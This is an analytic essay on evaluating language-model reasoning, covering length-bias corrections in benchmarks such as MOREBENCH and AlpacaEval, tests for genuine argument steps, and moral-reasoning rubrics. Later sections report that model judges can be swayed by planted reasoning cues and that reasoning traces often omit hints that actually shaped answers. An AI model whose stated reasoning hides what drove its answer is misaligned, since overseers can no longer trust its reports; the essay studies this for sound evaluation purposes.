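*MOREBENCH* uses a simpler correction for its scores on moral dilemmas. A longer text has more chances to satisfy the criteria in a rubric, so the benchmark publishes a second score that takes length into account:

corrected score = mean score × 1,000 / mean length in characters

Suppose one model has a mean score of 0.70 and writes 4,000 characters on average, and another scores 0.45 with 2,000. Their corrected scores are 0.175 and 0.225, so the second model moves ahead. If the first model halved its average length and kept its raw score, its corrected score would double to 0.35. To get the same gain without shortening its responses, it would need a raw score of 1.40, but the maximum is 1.

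The correction assumes that a response twice as long should score twice as high. A rubric with a maximum score can't work that way, because a response that already meets more than half of the weighted criteria can't double its score. Later criteria are also likely to take more words to meet than the first few, since writers usually deal with the obvious considerations first. The correction drastically changed the ranking of 14 models, as these six examples show.

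| Model | Raw score (%) | Mean length (characters) | Corrected score (%) | Raw rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77.6 | 5,995 | 12.9 | 1 | 9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.6 | 4,802 | 15.7 | 2 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.0 | 6,398 | 11.7 | 4 | 13 |
| GPT-5 | 73.2 | 4,019 | 18.2 | 7 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 65.5 | 2,274 | 28.8 | 13 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.4 | 2,069 | 30.6 | 14 | 1 |

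Claude Sonnet 4 went from last to first. The corrected order is almost the same as the order from shortest to longest. The first eight places match exactly, and the other six differ only by three swaps between neighbours. The highest raw score is 1.2 times the lowest, while the longest mean length is 3.1 times the shortest. When lengths vary so much more than scores, dividing score by length mostly ranks models by brevity.

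Dividing by length also changes how models rank on their reasoning traces. *MOREBENCH* compares models of different sizes within five families. The largest model had the highest raw trace score in none of them, but the highest length-corrected score in four. *MOREBENCH* explains this by saying that large models can do more of the reasoning without writing it down. But dividing by length favours any model with a shorter trace, whatever the reason. For closed models, the visible trace is usually a generated summary, so its length also depends on how the developer summarises. Claude Opus 4.1, a closed model, rose from tenth to first on traces after the correction.

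The same doubt applies to the correlation between trace and response scores, which was higher with the correction than without it. The mean lengths of traces and responses correlate at about 0.36 across the 14 models. Dividing both scores by length can therefore raise the correlation between them, even if the quality of a model's trace is unrelated to the quality of its response.

Response A has about 340 characters and response B about 1,000, so the same formula would nearly triple A's score and leave B's unchanged. This ranks the two correctly, but the fuller version of A would need nearly three times A's raw score to match A's corrected score. A response consisting only of "Ask HR today to let you tell him" has 33 characters. If it earned a raw score of 0.05 for giving a practical step, its corrected score would be about 1.5, higher than a perfect 1,000-character response could get. *MOREBENCH*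 avoids such results for single responses by applying the formula to averages over many cases, but a model that always gave one-line advice would still benefit.

Dubois and colleagues tried several gentler forms of division. The best one divided the win rate by a logistic function of the average difference in length, so the correction levels off when the difference is very large. Its rank correlation with Arena was 0.96, compared with 0.94 for ordinary win rates and 0.98 for the regression.

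*MOREBENCH* justifies its length correction by arguing that people have to decide moral dilemmas in limited time, so models should be efficient as well as thorough. Efficiency is reasonable to measure, but the corrected score measures points per character, and a model can score high on that while leaving out half of what matters.

### Comparing responses of similar length

An evaluator can also avoid the length difference by comparing only responses of about equal length. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) introduces AdapAlpaca, a version of AlpacaEval that does this. GPT-4 wrote reference answers in five 200-word bands, covering lengths up to 1,000 words, and the judge compares each response with the reference answer in the same band.

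Hu and colleagues support this design with an account of what a win rate measures. They treat the quality a judge perceives as the sum of two parts, desirability and information mass. Desirability is the probability that the judge will accept a response. It depends on qualities such as consistency and toxicity, not on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, measured by conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the response is, given the instruction.

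To test the account, they varied one part while trying to keep the other constant. Repeating GPT-4's response three times made it longer without adding information, and its win rate fell below the 50 per cent expected of the original. Asking for long responses with broad, unrelated detail also lowered the win rate when the information mass was similar. Asking for comprehensive coverage raised both the information mass and the win rate. They conclude that length affects this judge mainly through the information that comes with it.

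That conclusion strengthens the objection to removing length. If a judge prefers long responses because they contain more information, the preference is partly justified. But entropy doesn't distinguish a new premise from an irrelevant fact. Response B's remark about the dignity of every stakeholder may add to the information mass, though it contributes nothing to the decision.

Hu and colleagues also compared their method with the regression. They asked GPT-4 for concise responses, detailed responses, and responses that were detailed, relevant and logical. The table shows the percentage of comparisons these responses won, first against AlpacaEval's fixed reference answers and then against references of matched length.

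| Request | People, fixed reference | Judge, length-controlled | People, matched reference | Judge, matched reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

Hu and colleagues compare the first two columns and conclude that length control is unreliable because it differs from people's choices by up to 24 points. But length control estimates what the judge would choose at equal length, whereas people in the first column chose between responses of unequal length. Using the third column is a better comparison and reduces the gaps to about 6, 2 and 10 points, though it is still rough because the references also changed. The last row is still evidence against length control, because people preferred those responses at matched length and length control removed their whole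 advantage.

Matching gave a more moderate result for direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses and often makes its responses longer. In the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model, it raised the average length from 184 to 267 words and the win rate against fixed references by 8.3 points. With matched references, the gain was 7.0 points. For the two smaller models, the gains fell from 6.5 to 5.1 points and from 4.7 to 3.2. If the matched figures are right, most of the improvement in all three models was not due to length.

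The method assumes that responses in the same band are close enough in length, and that each band's reference is a fair comparison. Responses A and B show that the first assumption can fail. Both have fewer than 200 words, so AdapAlpaca would treat them as matched even though one is more than twice as long as the other. Narrower bands would solve this but leave fewer pairs. If one model always writes more than another, there may be no matching pairs.

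Dubois and colleagues tested a related method that averages two win rates for a model, one from instructions where its response was longer and one from instructions where it was shorter. The method needs enough cases of both kinds. The truncation trick raised the win rate by 40.8 points under this method, compared with 8.5 points under the regression.

A reference of matching length can also be a poor comparison when the question doesn't need that many words. In one of Hu and colleagues' cases, the task was to decide whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4 preferred an answer of more than 500 words to a much shorter reference, while people preferred the reference. When the reference was of similar length, GPT-4 and the people agreed. But that comparison could only show which of two overlong answers was better, and people had originally objected that the answer was too long.

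Matching works well for comparing response B with the fuller version of A. Both have about 150 words, so a judge can't prefer either for its length, and the padding in B takes up space that the fuller version of A uses for argument. But strict matching rules out comparing the fuller version with the original, which would show whether the additional considerations improved the argument.

### Cutting a response down to its argument

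The other corrections rely on a word count to stand for padding. An editor can instead find the padding by reading. The procedure has four steps:

1. List the response's conclusion, its premises, the inferences that connect them and any other relevant considerations it raises.
2. Delete everything that none of these needs, without rewording or adding anything.
3. Have a second person check that every item on the list is still there.
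4. Give the original and the edited version to different raters, or to the same model judge in separate sessions, and compare the scores.

The edited version's score is an estimate of the argument's worth by itself, and the difference between the two scores is an estimate of the padding's effect. Both versions make the same argument, so the difference can't be due to extra substance in the longer one. This is an advantage over regression, which estimates the effect of length from responses that also differ in many other ways.

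Response A barely changes under this procedure because each of its sentences supplies a premise or advice. The fuller version keeps its extra considerations. Response B might shrink to "Professional ethics places great value on discretion. Friendship carries obligations of its own. Seek guidance." A rater who scored the original high and this version low was rewarding something other than argument.

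Nobody seems to have tested this procedure on moral advice, but research on needless length suggests that reviewers are likely to disagree about which text is necessary. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) measured how many characters 76 models wrote beyond a minimal sufficient answer, the shortest one that is still correct, clear and sufficient. They argue that a plain character count can't measure verbosity because it mixes necessary text with unnecessary text. Their 304 prompts suited short answers, such as the name of a capital city or a single line of code. Even so, they had to rewrite or drop prompts when reviewers kept disagreeing about the minimal answer.

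Editors will disagree more often when the response is about a dilemma. One may cut "you promised to keep this quiet" because the manager already knows it, while another keeps it as the premise for the duty. Some of the drop in score may also reflect lost clarity, because the deleted text can include sentences that made the argument easier to follow, such as those announcing what comes next. The rule against rewording prevents editors from repairing the argument as they tidy up the wording, for example by adding a "because" that the original lacked.

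Using a language model as the editor saves time but introduces errors. Borisov and colleagues describe an earlier measure, ConCISE, which uses a model to compress a response in three ways and a model judge to check that the meaning is preserved. They note that ConCISE's results depend on the choice of model and prompt. For ratings of reasoning, a person should at least check a sample of the model's cuts, especially for lost qualifications.

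### Which correction to use, and what to report

Regression suits a leaderboard with many thousands of votes, where nobody can read every response and the aim is to compare models in general. Matching suits a comparison under a fixed word limit, which an evaluator can also set in the prompt. Division suits the narrower question of how much a reader gets from a given amount of reading. Editing is the best of the four for judging how well particular responses reason, and it is practical for a few dozen responses because a person can read them all.

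Some preferences for length don't need correcting, as Soumik's truncation pairs showed, so an evaluator can leave the scores unadjusted if the judge scores padded copies about the same as the originals.

Where a correction is needed, the evaluator should report the raw score, the corrected score and the mean length. When a judge favours length and the longer responses also tend to contain more argument, the raw score gives too much credit for length and a regression is likely to give too little, so the right figure probably lies between them. If the two scores put a pair of models in different orders, as they did for Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-235B, the evaluator needs to read some of the responses to find out whether the longer ones contain more argument or more padding.

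## How can a stepwise argument be told from text that only looks like one?

Correcting for length does not show whether a response contains an argument. A model can easily produce headings, numbered points and words such as "therefore" without any sentence giving a reason for another, so a reader has to check whether the claims support each other.

### Finding the steps

A step is a claim that supports a later claim, so a reader would have less reason to accept the later claim without it. The relation between the two is called a support link. A definition or a word of sympathy may be useful without being a step.

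A reader can look for steps in four stages:

1. Mark the conclusion, which in advice is whatever the response recommends.
2. List the premises, the claims that the response makes without arguing for them.
3. Draw a link from each claim to any later claim it supports, ignoring words such as "so" and "therefore". Write down anything the reader has to add to make a link work.
4. Delete each step in turn, then suppose that it is false, and ask each time whether the conclusion still follows.

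The fourth stage, the deletion test, includes negation because deletion alone can mislead. The manager already knows that she promised to keep the layoff quiet, so a reader who deletes that claim from response A may still assume it without noticing and decide that the argument never needed it. If the reader instead supposes that she made no promise, the advice to go to HR first loses its point.

| Claim in response A | What it supports | If the claim were false |
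|---|---|---|
| She promised to keep this quiet | Asking HR before telling him | She could tell him at once |
| The company relies on the promise | Asking HR before telling him | Breaking the promise would matter less |
| He would take on a mortgage just before losing his income | Telling him, or getting him to delay | There would be no harm to prevent |
| He couldn't easily undo the purchase | Acting today | She could wait for the announcement |
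| The company loses little if he learns early | Asking HR to agree | HR would have a good reason to refuse |

Every claim in response A affects the advice. The argument also needs a claim that response A leaves out, that a serious loss to the friend outweighs a small one to the company even when a promise is at stake. This claim belongs on the list of additions even though most readers would grant it, because someone who thinks promises bind regardless of the consequences will reject the argument there.

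Response B is harder to mark up because its main conclusion, that the right choice "honours your values while respecting everyone involved", doesn't rule out any course of action. The conclusion would stand just as well if professional ethics placed little value on discretion, or if friendship carried no obligations. Response B does contain one support link. It opens by saying that the situation is complex, which gives the manager some reason to follow its later advice to seek guidance, since she wouldn't need any if the situation were simple. By this test, then, response B has one step, which would support the same advice to anybody with a difficult decision.

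A harder case is a response that has specific facts and a definite conclusion but leaves out the connection. This one is also invented:

> First, you made a promise, and trust is the foundation of any workplace. Second, your friend is buying a house, which is one of life's biggest decisions. Therefore, after careful reflection, you should speak to HR.

Anyone who knows about the layoff can see why the house matters, but the response never explains it. The reader has to add the loss of income, the difficulty of undoing the purchase and the small cost to the company, which make up most of response A. A rater who doesn't list these additions may credit the response with an argument the rater supplied.

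The deletion test takes judgement because advice rarely follows with certainty, so the reader usually has to decide how much a deletion weakens the support. The test can also make a reason seem unnecessary when another reason is sufficient by itself. If response A added that HR had let another manager warn a friend early, either that precedent or the small cost to the company might be reason enough to ask. Each would seem unnecessary if deleted alone, so the reader also has to delete them together. The test doesn't show whether the premises are true, so the reader has to check them separately.

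### Scoring each step with a model

Researchers have automated parts of this procedure, mostly for mathematics. ROSCOE (2023), an early set of metrics, scored chains of reasoning for qualities such as grammar, factuality, redundancy and coherence. Do, Hwang and colleagues (2025) write in *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* that ROSCOE relied on comparing each chain with a reference solution, which limits the credit it can give to a valid solution that takes another route. That would be a serious drawback when judging responses to a dilemma with several defensible answers.

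Do and colleagues' method, CaSE, needs no reference. A model judge scores each step for relevance (whether it addresses a necessary part of the problem) and coherence (whether it follows from the steps before it). For each step, CaSE gives the judge only the question and the earlier steps, so that later steps can't make a weak one look better.

To check the method, Do and colleagues had specialists in mathematics teaching label every step in 200 solutions. Among flawed solutions to grade-school problems, 52 per cent of those in which every step was relevant and coherent still reached the right answer, compared with 24 per cent of the rest. Hiding the later steps mainly helped model judges decide whether a step was correct. On the grade-school problems, Qwen2.5-72B's agreement with the human labels rose from 75 to 93 per cent for correctness, but by little more than a percentage point for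 relevance and coherence.

The restriction also prevents the judge from applying the deletion test. In response A, the promise supports advice that comes three sentences later, and a judge that has read only the first sentence can't know that. An evaluator could combine the two methods by reading forwards to see whether each claim follows, then backwards from the conclusion to see whether each was needed.

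Other methods check different parts of the argument. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) compares two traces that both reach the correct answer, and its prompt instructs the judge to penalise digressions and redundant statements that contribute nothing to the current inference. In *GRACE* (2026), the judge labels each step by whether a supplied text supports it. If that text were the manager's question, response A's claim that the company loses little would fail, because nothing she wrote supports it. That criticism is fair, but good advice often has to draw on outside knowledge, so a rater of advice can't treat every such failure as a fault.

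### Do the trappings of reasoning mislead judges?

These methods work only if the judge can tell real support from the appearance of it. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models*, tested this on 17 models with a benchmark called THEATER. The models chose between two options in eight sets of 100 items. Four sets contained preference data, where one response is labelled as better, and four contained factual questions.

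In one group of experiments, Wang and colleagues put a short cue between the two options, such as "wait wait", "let me think" or "However, on the second thought". They report that accuracy dropped by 10 to 15 per cent on the most vulnerable preference data and by about 2 to 9 per cent on factual questions. These seem to be relative drops. On preference pairs about truthfulness, models that don't write a trace chose correctly 65 per cent of the time without a cue and 54 to 57 per cent with one, a loss of 8 to 11 percentage points.

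The result is hard to interpret because the wrong option always came second in these experiments. A cue that pushes a judge towards whatever comes next would lower accuracy in this order, but raise it if the right option came second. A judge might also take "However, on the second thought" as withdrawing the option before it, which would be a misreading of the layout rather than a preference for text that resembles reasoning. In a smaller trial with "let me think" and history questions, accuracy fell for six of nine models and rose for the other three.

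In another group of experiments, Wang and colleagues avoided the problem of order by randomising the positions of the two options, and added a passage supporting the wrong one after both. Some passages only asserted that experts agreed, while others imitated an argument in several steps. On the truthfulness pairs, models that don't write a trace averaged 49 per cent correct after the bare assertion and 60 per cent after the imitation argument. Reasoning models, which do write one, averaged 44 and 60 per cent. On chemistry questions, the two kinds of passage reduced accuracy by similar amounts. Both kinds swayed the judges, but the imitation arguments didn't persuade them more than a one-line appeal to authority.

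Asking judges to check themselves for superficial influences gave mixed results. On chemistry questions with the short cues, it raised the average accuracy of reasoning models by 4 to 10 percentage points. On the truthfulness pairs, it lowered their average by as much as 8 points, but that drop came from a single model, o1-mini, which fell from 99 per cent to 20. The average of the other nine hardly changed.

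### What happens when the judge sees the trace?

A model's reasoning trace gives a judge more to check, but it can also make the answer seem more convincing. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026), Qwen3-8B answered 500 factual questions and got 23.2 per cent right. Ten judges decided whether they were sure each answer was correct, once from the answer alone and once with the trace. The table shows the percentage of answers that four of the judges passed, without and then with the trace. The last two columns are calculated from the error rates in the paper.

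| Judge | All answers | Wrong answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8 → 88.0 | 50 → 86 | 84 → 96 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.8 → 35.4 | 45 → 23 | 91 → 75 |
| GPT-4o | 44.0 → 41.2 | 30 → 29 | 89 → 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0 → 18.8 | 29 → 8 | 91 → 56 |

The trace led Qwen3-8B to accept most of the wrong answers. Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges such as Claude can use a trace to find errors, and Claude accepted far fewer wrong answers with the trace than without it. But it also rejected 44 per cent of the correct ones, up from 9 per cent. Claude's verdicts were right 84.0 per cent of the time with the trace and 75.8 per cent without it. Since most of the answers were wrong, a judge that rejected everything would have been right 76.8 per cent of the time. Much of the improvement may therefore come from Claude becoming stricter about every answer, rather than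 better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

Strong judges did much worse with traces from a stronger model. DeepSeek-V3.1's answers were correct 46.4 per cent of the time. Claude accepted 48.8 per cent of them without seeing the traces and 69.8 per cent with the traces, while GPT-4o's acceptance rate rose from 52.8 to 91.6 per cent. With the traces, GPT-4o accepted 87 per cent of the wrong answers, up from 17 per cent without them. The judges gave their verdicts without any analysis of their own, and might have accepted fewer wrong answers if they had worked through the question first.

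Tu and colleagues also inserted four true but irrelevant statements into Qwen3-8B's traces, including one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. A reader applying the deletion test would strike these out and judge the rest as before, but all six judges in this experiment passed fewer answers when the statements came first. GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 48.6 to 18.4 per cent when they came first, and to 39.2 per cent when they came last. So judges can react strongly to text that plainly doesn't belong, but they may find it harder to notice padding that stays on the subject, like most of response B.

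### Computing depth without a judge

For some problems, a program can work out how far an argument got. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ReEfBench*, generated logic puzzles in which every valid inference is known in advance. A puzzle gives the model some premises and asks whether a conclusion is true. Each claim has a logical depth:

- A premise has depth 0.
- Any other claim has depth *k* if *k* layers of inference are enough to derive it from the premises, and fewer are not.

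For example, "Rex is a vertebrate" follows at depth 1 from "Rex is a dog" and "all dogs are vertebrates". If all vertebrates are animals, "Rex is an animal" follows at depth 2. An invalid claim gets no credit for depth, however confident its wording.

The scoring program splits the output into sentences at punctuation marks. A language model then extracts the logical claims from the sentences, and fixed rules check each claim and calculate its depth. Compared with human labels on 1,000 samples, the extraction had an F1 score (a measure that combines missed and mistaken labels) of 94.3 per cent. Fu and colleagues tested 25 models. The table shows results for the hardest puzzles, which have 11 irrelevant premises and a conclusion at depth 11.

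| Model | Average depth reached | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 10.5 | 16,800 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, thinking on | 10.3 | 3,500 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, thinking off | 7.8 | 1,400 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking on | 8.5 | 4,100 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking off | 5.7 | 1,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | 4.8 | 6,000 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking on | 4.4 | 1,700 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking off | 4.7 | 700 |

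DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B wrote far more than Claude, but its reasoning was less than half as deep. Fu and colleagues found that small models like this one often included planning and reflection in the right places without advancing the proof. Length still had some value, since Claude and the large Qwen3 model both went deeper with thinking on, but the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote more than twice as much and got no deeper.

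This measure doesn't transfer directly to advice. Fu and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for open-ended questions, and nobody has a complete list of valid inferences for the manager's dilemma. Logical depth is also narrower than depth of reasoning. Response A has roughly two layers, one from the facts to a comparison of the losses and another from that comparison to the advice. A third layer wouldn't necessarily improve it, but considering the other employees might, even though that would add breadth, not layers.

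### Why a longer trace is not a deeper one

We can reasonably expect harder problems to need longer traces. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) defines reasoning as a search in which both the next step and the decision to stop depend on what has been found so far. A model that always wrote the same number of steps couldn't carry out such a search.

Some evidence fits this account. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-20B tended to write more on items that took people longer, with correlations of 0.34 and 0.30 at low and high reasoning effort. The higher setting raised accuracy only from 82.5 to 86.3 per cent across all 160 items, but from 53.8 to 69.2 per cent on the third that people found hardest.

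A fair test of whether length itself helps must therefore hold the difficulty of the question fixed. Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, sampled ten outputs per question from two small reasoning models and ranked each question's outputs by length. Accuracy tended to rise and then fall as length increased. It peaked at the second-shortest output in two of the four combinations of model and dataset, at the fourth-shortest in another, and at the shortest in the last. For more than 60 per cent of questions, the shortest output was correct.

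The gap looks much larger across different questions. On the MATH dataset, wrong outputs averaged more than 6,000 tokens and correct ones fewer than 3,000. Differences in difficulty probably explain part of this. Su and colleagues also stopped every output at about 8,000 tokens, so some of the longest may have failed only because they were cut off.

They then trained the models to prefer shorter outputs, whether or not the answer was right. Accuracy held up fairly well, and correct outputs became 10 to 25 per cent shorter. This suggests the models didn't need some of the original text to reach the answer, though a person checking the work might still have found it useful.

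Asking a model for reasoning can even lower its accuracy. *When Reasoning Collapses* (Ikramullah, Majeed and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts that asked for a direct answer with prompts that asked for reasoning, using puzzles about family relationships and logical entailment. Asking for reasoning helped a little when a puzzle needed few inferences, but the gain shrank and often reversed as the number of inferences grew. On entailment puzzles that needed more than two inferences, GPT-5 did worse when asked to reason.

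### Measuring effort inside the model

If the number of tokens is a poor measure of effort, the processing behind each token may be a better one. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers before it predicts the next token, and researchers can read off a provisional prediction at every layer. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, call a token deep-thinking if this prediction settles late. Their calculation works as follows:

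1. At each layer, convert the model's internal state into probabilities for the next token.
2. Measure how far those probabilities are from the final layer's, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.
3. Find the first layer at which the divergence is 0.5 or less.
4. Count the token as deep-thinking if that layer falls in roughly the last 15 per cent of the stack. In a model with 36 layers, this means layer 31 or later.

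The deep-thinking ratio is the share of a response's tokens that are deep-thinking tokens, meaning those that settle late. In one example, words such as "and" settled early, while the tokens after a plus or equals sign settled late. Adding predictable filler would therefore lengthen a response but lower its ratio.

The researchers tested the ratio on eight model variants and four sets of hard mathematics and science questions. For each of the 32 combinations, they sorted the outputs into five groups by their ratio and calculated the correlation between the ratio and accuracy across the groups. The average correlation was 0.687. The same method with token count gave an average of −0.594, so longer outputs were usually less accurate. Longer outputs were more accurate in three combinations, all with GPT-OSS-120B at low effort.

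A correlation between five group averages is usually much higher than one between individual outputs, so 0.687 doesn't mean that the ratio reliably indicates whether a particular answer is right. The ratio also does only modestly better than preferring shorter outputs, which would score 0.594. In a further experiment, Chen, Peng and colleagues used the ratio to choose which half of 48 attempts should vote on an answer. On one set of competition problems, calculating it from only the first 50 tokens gave 94.7 per cent accuracy, about the same as using the whole output. Fifty tokens can hardly contain the argument for a competition problem, so the ratio isn't measuring whether the finished steps support the conclusion there.

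The ratio also requires access to the model's internal states. An evaluator with only a response, or with a closed model, can't calculate it.

### A sound argument may not be how the model got there

Nwadike and colleagues want evaluators to assess traces for both validity and faithfulness. A trace is valid if its reasoning is sound, which is different from the validity of a rating. It is faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. *GRACE* calls a step faithful if a supplied text supports it, so a faithfulness score can have either meaning. An evaluator can use the deletion test to check whether an argument is sound, but cannot tell from reading the argument whether the model relied on it.

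Testing whether a reasoning trace shows what led to the answer requires an experiment. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without one of six kinds of hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so the study checked whether the trace mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces did so 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. Traces that left the hint out were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so greater length did not indicate a more faithful account.

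The result concerns older models and hints that the researchers planted, and models may disclose ordinary considerations more often. But a newer study, *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026), finds a similar problem in the explanations that model judges give for their verdicts. It showed judges two summaries of the same document, one by a language model and one by an older program that extracts sentences. The labels saying which was which were hidden, correct, swapped, or replaced with an uninformative badge. The judges' verdicts and explanations shifted substantially with the labels, even though the summaries stayed the same.

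Tapwal and colleagues also measured how much a judge's explanation changed when the labels were swapped but the verdict stayed the same. If the judge then praises different qualities in the same summary, its explanation is a poor guide to the summary. Both verdicts and explanations became much steadier when the judge had to write notes with quoted evidence and finalize them before stating a preference. Evaluators who use a model judge's explanation to understand a score could also have the judge finalize such notes first.

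How much faithfulness matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The manager can check response A's argument against the facts and act on it, however the model arrived at it. A developer who wants to predict what the model will advise in other cases has to change the facts in the prompt. If the model still recommends going to HR today when the friend can cancel the purchase at no cost, the difficulty of undoing the purchase probably did not produce the advice, even though it is a real step in the written argument.

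## How can moral reasoning be scored apart from moral vocabulary?

A response can use the language of ethics without reasoning about the case. One *MOREBENCH* case concerned whether to give away COVID tests or charge a little for them to pay for better ones. Claude Opus 4.1's trace included a promise of balanced analysis and the phrase "a classic utilitarian vs. deontological ethics dilemma". A model judge gave credit for a next step only to a smaller Qwen model's trace, which proposed free tests for the poorest people and sales to everyone else. The Qwen trace also named ethical theories, so naming them is not a fault, but it can't replace a proposal.

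An evaluator can separate vocabulary from reasoning by giving marks for four steps:

1. Naming a value, such as loyalty or fairness.
2. Identifying the fact that makes the value relevant to this case.
3. Weighing it against whatever conflicts with it.
4. Reaching a recommendation that follows from the weighing.

Naming a value takes the least work, because "friendship" applies to any case involving a friend. The table gives one sample criterion for each step in the manager's case, with weights on *MOREBENCH*'s scale.

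| Step | Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming | Mentions both the duty of confidence and the friend's interests | +1 | Yes | Yes |
| Fact | States that the friend would take on a mortgage just before losing his income | +3 | Yes | No |
| Weighing | Gives a reason from the case for letting one consideration give way to another | +3 | Yes | No |
| Recommendation | Recommends a definite action that follows from that reason | +3 | Yes | No |

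Response A gets all 10 points and response B gets 1. A response that advised silence could also get all 10, for example by arguing that a leak would alarm other people who are about to lose their jobs. Response A's argument may still be incomplete, since none of the four criteria covers those people.

The result depends heavily on how the criteria are worded. If an editor loosens the last two to "acknowledges competing considerations" and "offers a way forward", response B meets both and its score rises from 10 to 70 per cent. If the second criterion also becomes "considers the effect on the friend", a generous judge might give response B full marks.

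Classifying responses by the kind of reason they appeal to doesn't solve this problem. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues ask whether models reason morally or only sound as if they do. They used model judges to sort more than 600 responses into Kohlberg's stages of moral development, a psychological scale running from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. Response B might rank high on such a scale because it talks about dignity and integrity, even though it completes only the first of the four steps.

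### How *MOREBENCH* calculates a score

*MOREBENCH* has 1,000 dilemmas and 23,018 criteria, written by 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy. A second expert reviewed each rubric. In 59 per cent of the cases a person wants advice, and in the rest an AI system has to decide what to do itself. The formula for one case, as printed, is:

*s* = Σ sgn(*p*) · *r* · *p* / Σ |*p*|

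Here *p* is the weight of a criterion, sgn(*p*) is its sign (+1 or −1), and *r* is +1 or −1, which *MOREBENCH* describes as representing whether the response fulfils the criterion. Taken literally, this definition would reward bad advice. In one case, a climber named Alex shows signs of altitude sickness on a Himalayan expedition, and a criterion with a weight of −3 applies if the response recommends leaving him behind with a colleague. A response that recommends this would gain three points, since (−1) × (+1) × (−3) = +3.

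The appendix on the metric doesn't correct this, but the accompanying text makes the intention clear. Fulfilling a negative criterion should lower the score, and the results count a negative criterion as satisfied when the response avoids the fault. So *r* has to mean "satisfied", not "fulfilled". The scale also needs adjusting, because the formula runs from −1 to 1 while *MOREBENCH* describes scores from 0 to 100. The published results fit a simpler version, which ignores the signs of the weights:

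score = weight of satisfied criteria / weight of all criteria

The rubric for the Himalayan case has 20 criteria with a total weight of 51. A response that never decides whether to continue loses 3 points for having no conclusion, 3 for not justifying it and 2 for not connecting it to the values at stake, but scores 84 per cent if it satisfies everything else. A blank response scores 12 per cent because it avoids the two faults that carry penalties. Across the whole benchmark, penalties make up about a tenth of the total weight.

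*MOREBENCH* gives credit for avoided faults so that it can distinguish a response that does nothing useful from one that does only harm. HealthBench, an earlier benchmark for medical responses, divides by the positive weights alone and raises any negative total to zero, so both responses get the same score.

A model judge, GPT-OSS-120B, reads the text and marks each criterion as met or not met. The wording of each criterion must therefore distinguish arguing for a point from mentioning it, and the judge must apply that distinction. In a case about an AI chess tutor, one criterion is whether the response considers that students will do worse in tournaments if their thinking is stunted. The judge passed GPT-5-mini's trace, which repeated the coaches' worry about critical thinking from the prompt and noted that a championship was close, but never connected the two by saying that the students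 would play worse.

### Weak, medium and strong answers of the same length

To check that the rubrics measure quality, *MOREBENCH* had six experts take 30 of the cases and write a weak, a medium and a strong answer to each. All the answers were about 500 words long and defended a randomly assigned conclusion. Five other experts wrote strong answers defending the opposite conclusion. Scores differed significantly between the three levels of quality. The two sets of strong answers averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that chance could easily explain, so the rubrics don't seem to favour one side of a dilemma.

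Fixing the length matters because the strong answers might otherwise have scored higher just for being longer. In a 500-word answer, a writer who adds a consideration has to write less about the others.

The experiment did not hold vocabulary constant, however. The instructions asked for "more sophisticated vocabulary" in medium answers than in weak ones, and for precise language in strong answers. They also required weak answers to ignore important considerations and strong answers to analyse all of them, so the rubrics detected a difference in coverage that the writers had created on purpose. A fourth kind of answer would separate reasoning from vocabulary more directly. It would be 500 words long and name every value in the strong answer, but leave out the facts and the weighing. If it scored close to the strong answer, the rubric would be rewarding vocabulary.

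*MOREBENCH* also checked whether models with particular values score better. It compared the scores of 14 models with the priority each gives to 16 values, such as privacy and care, and found no significant correlation. With so few models, though, only a strong correlation would have been significant.

### Where models lost marks

Each criterion belongs to one of five dimensions. The table shows each dimension's share of the criteria and the average percentage of its criteria that the 14 models satisfied in their traces and responses.

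| Dimension | What it covers | Share of criteria (%) | Traces (%) | Responses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying | Relevant considerations and assumptions | 38.6 | 52.7 | 68.9 |
| Clear process | Systematic, well-supported reasoning | 13.1 | 53.6 | 72.1 |
| Logical process | How considerations combine into a judgement | 24.2 | 47.9 | 64.9 |
| Helpful outcome | Available actions and what they involve | 16.1 | 50.1 | 73.0 |
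| Harmless outcome | Avoiding illegal or harmful advice | 7.9 | 81.1 | 85.1 |

The text of *MOREBENCH* gives the average score for logical process in traces as 41.5 per cent, but the figures for the individual models average 47.9 per cent, which is the better number to use. Logical process is the weakest dimension in traces by either figure, and it is also the weakest in responses.

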